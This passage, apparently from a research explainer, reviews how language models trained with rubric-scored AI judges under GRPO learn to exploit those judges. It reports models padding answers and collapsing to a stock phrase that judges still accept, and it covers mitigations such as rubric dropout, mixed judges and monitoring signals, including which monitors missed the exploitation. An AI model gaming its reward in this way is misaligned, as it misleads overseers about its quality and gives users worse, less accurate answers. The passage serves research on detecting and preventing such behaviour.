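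Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on the medical questions and from 63% to 75% on the science questions. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise. A better judge therefore helped a great deal, but it still credited some criteria that the whole panel rejected.

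The two judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for things an answer only implied, or matched the topic without checking the specific claim. Both judges took the answers into account but overlooked enough detail for the model to gain credit it hadn't earned.

Training can also make a model worse when the judge applies its rubric correctly. With the rubric, the panel members preferred the model trained with gpt-oss-120b as the judge to the original medical model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

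The rubrics are a plausible reason. About 90% of their weight was on things an answer should contain and less than 9% on errors or other things it should avoid, so adding material was an easy way to raise the score. These ratings also come from AI judges, so the size of the decline is uncertain, but all three judges showed a decline.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make rubrics harder to exploit by removing a random 30% to 50% of the criteria from the reward at each step. They removed the same criteria for every answer to a question. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o mini as the judge, the science score it received from Claude Sonnet 4.6 peaked and then fell by 21.5 points by step 600. Dropping half the criteria reduced the fall to 16.4 points.

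This method should work best when a trick satisfies only one or two criteria. If a confident tone raises the judge's scores on every criterion, it will still raise them on whichever criteria remain. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing the rubric before training starts, which addresses missing or badly written criteria but not a judge that misapplies good ones.

### Mixing several judges

GRPO's division by σ can undo the benefit of averaging several judges' scores. Suppose ten judges score the four wrong answers from the earlier example, and only one judge gives an extra point for headings. The average scores are 3, 3, 3 and 3.1, which produce the same advantages as if all ten judges had given that point.

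*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes the same effect in a system that recommends items named by people. A choice with one vote out of 40 can get the same advantage as a unanimous one. The paper treats this as a worst case, and in practice other differences between answers would usually dilute the effect. Skipping the division would also help. So would giving credit only when all the judges agree, unless they share the same fault.

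Liu et al., Mahmoud et al. and Yang et al. each used a single judge for the reward in each training run, so their results don't show how robust a mixed panel would be.

### Monitoring a training run

The training judge's score is a poor warning signal. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, it peaked at or near the end, even when the panel's score had peaked much earlier. Simple statistics can reveal a complete collapse. In Zhao and colleagues' failed run, answer length fell sharply while the model moved rapidly away from its starting point. A gradual drift towards headings or extra material would be harder to notice.

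GRPO already computes an advantage for each response, so developers can easily check how strongly advantages correlate with length, headings and other surface features within each group. A rising correlation would be an early warning, but only for the features that developers measure, and some of those features may accompany real improvements.

Tests of content dependence are also more useful when developers repeat them on the model's latest answers. Shuffling the answers among the questions would have exposed the collapsed run immediately, because nearly all the answers were the same phrase and the judge would still have accepted about 90% of them. For less obvious faults, developers could regularly insert errors into current answers during training and check whether the score still falls as much as it did at the start.

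A stronger judge not used in training can score samples during the run. Yang and colleagues did this every 20 steps with a judge that cost about 20 times as much as the training judge. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. A constant difference in strictness couldn't explain this, because both scores would still move in the same direction. The stronger judge's errors could still change as the answers change.

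Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal that doesn't require a second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap should shrink as the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In each run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked, so it could indicate when to stop training.

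Another option is to have an AI agent search the training logs. Wang and colleagues gave one the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores from their six affected runs, without revealing which feature earned the bonus. The agent identified when the exploitation began to within 16 steps in five runs and was 82 steps late in the other. Simpler monitors that examined one step at a time missed the exploitation in three of the six runs, probably because a stock phrase looks harmless until someone compares early answers with late ones.

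People still need to read some of the answers, which is how Liu and colleagues discovered the misleading text.
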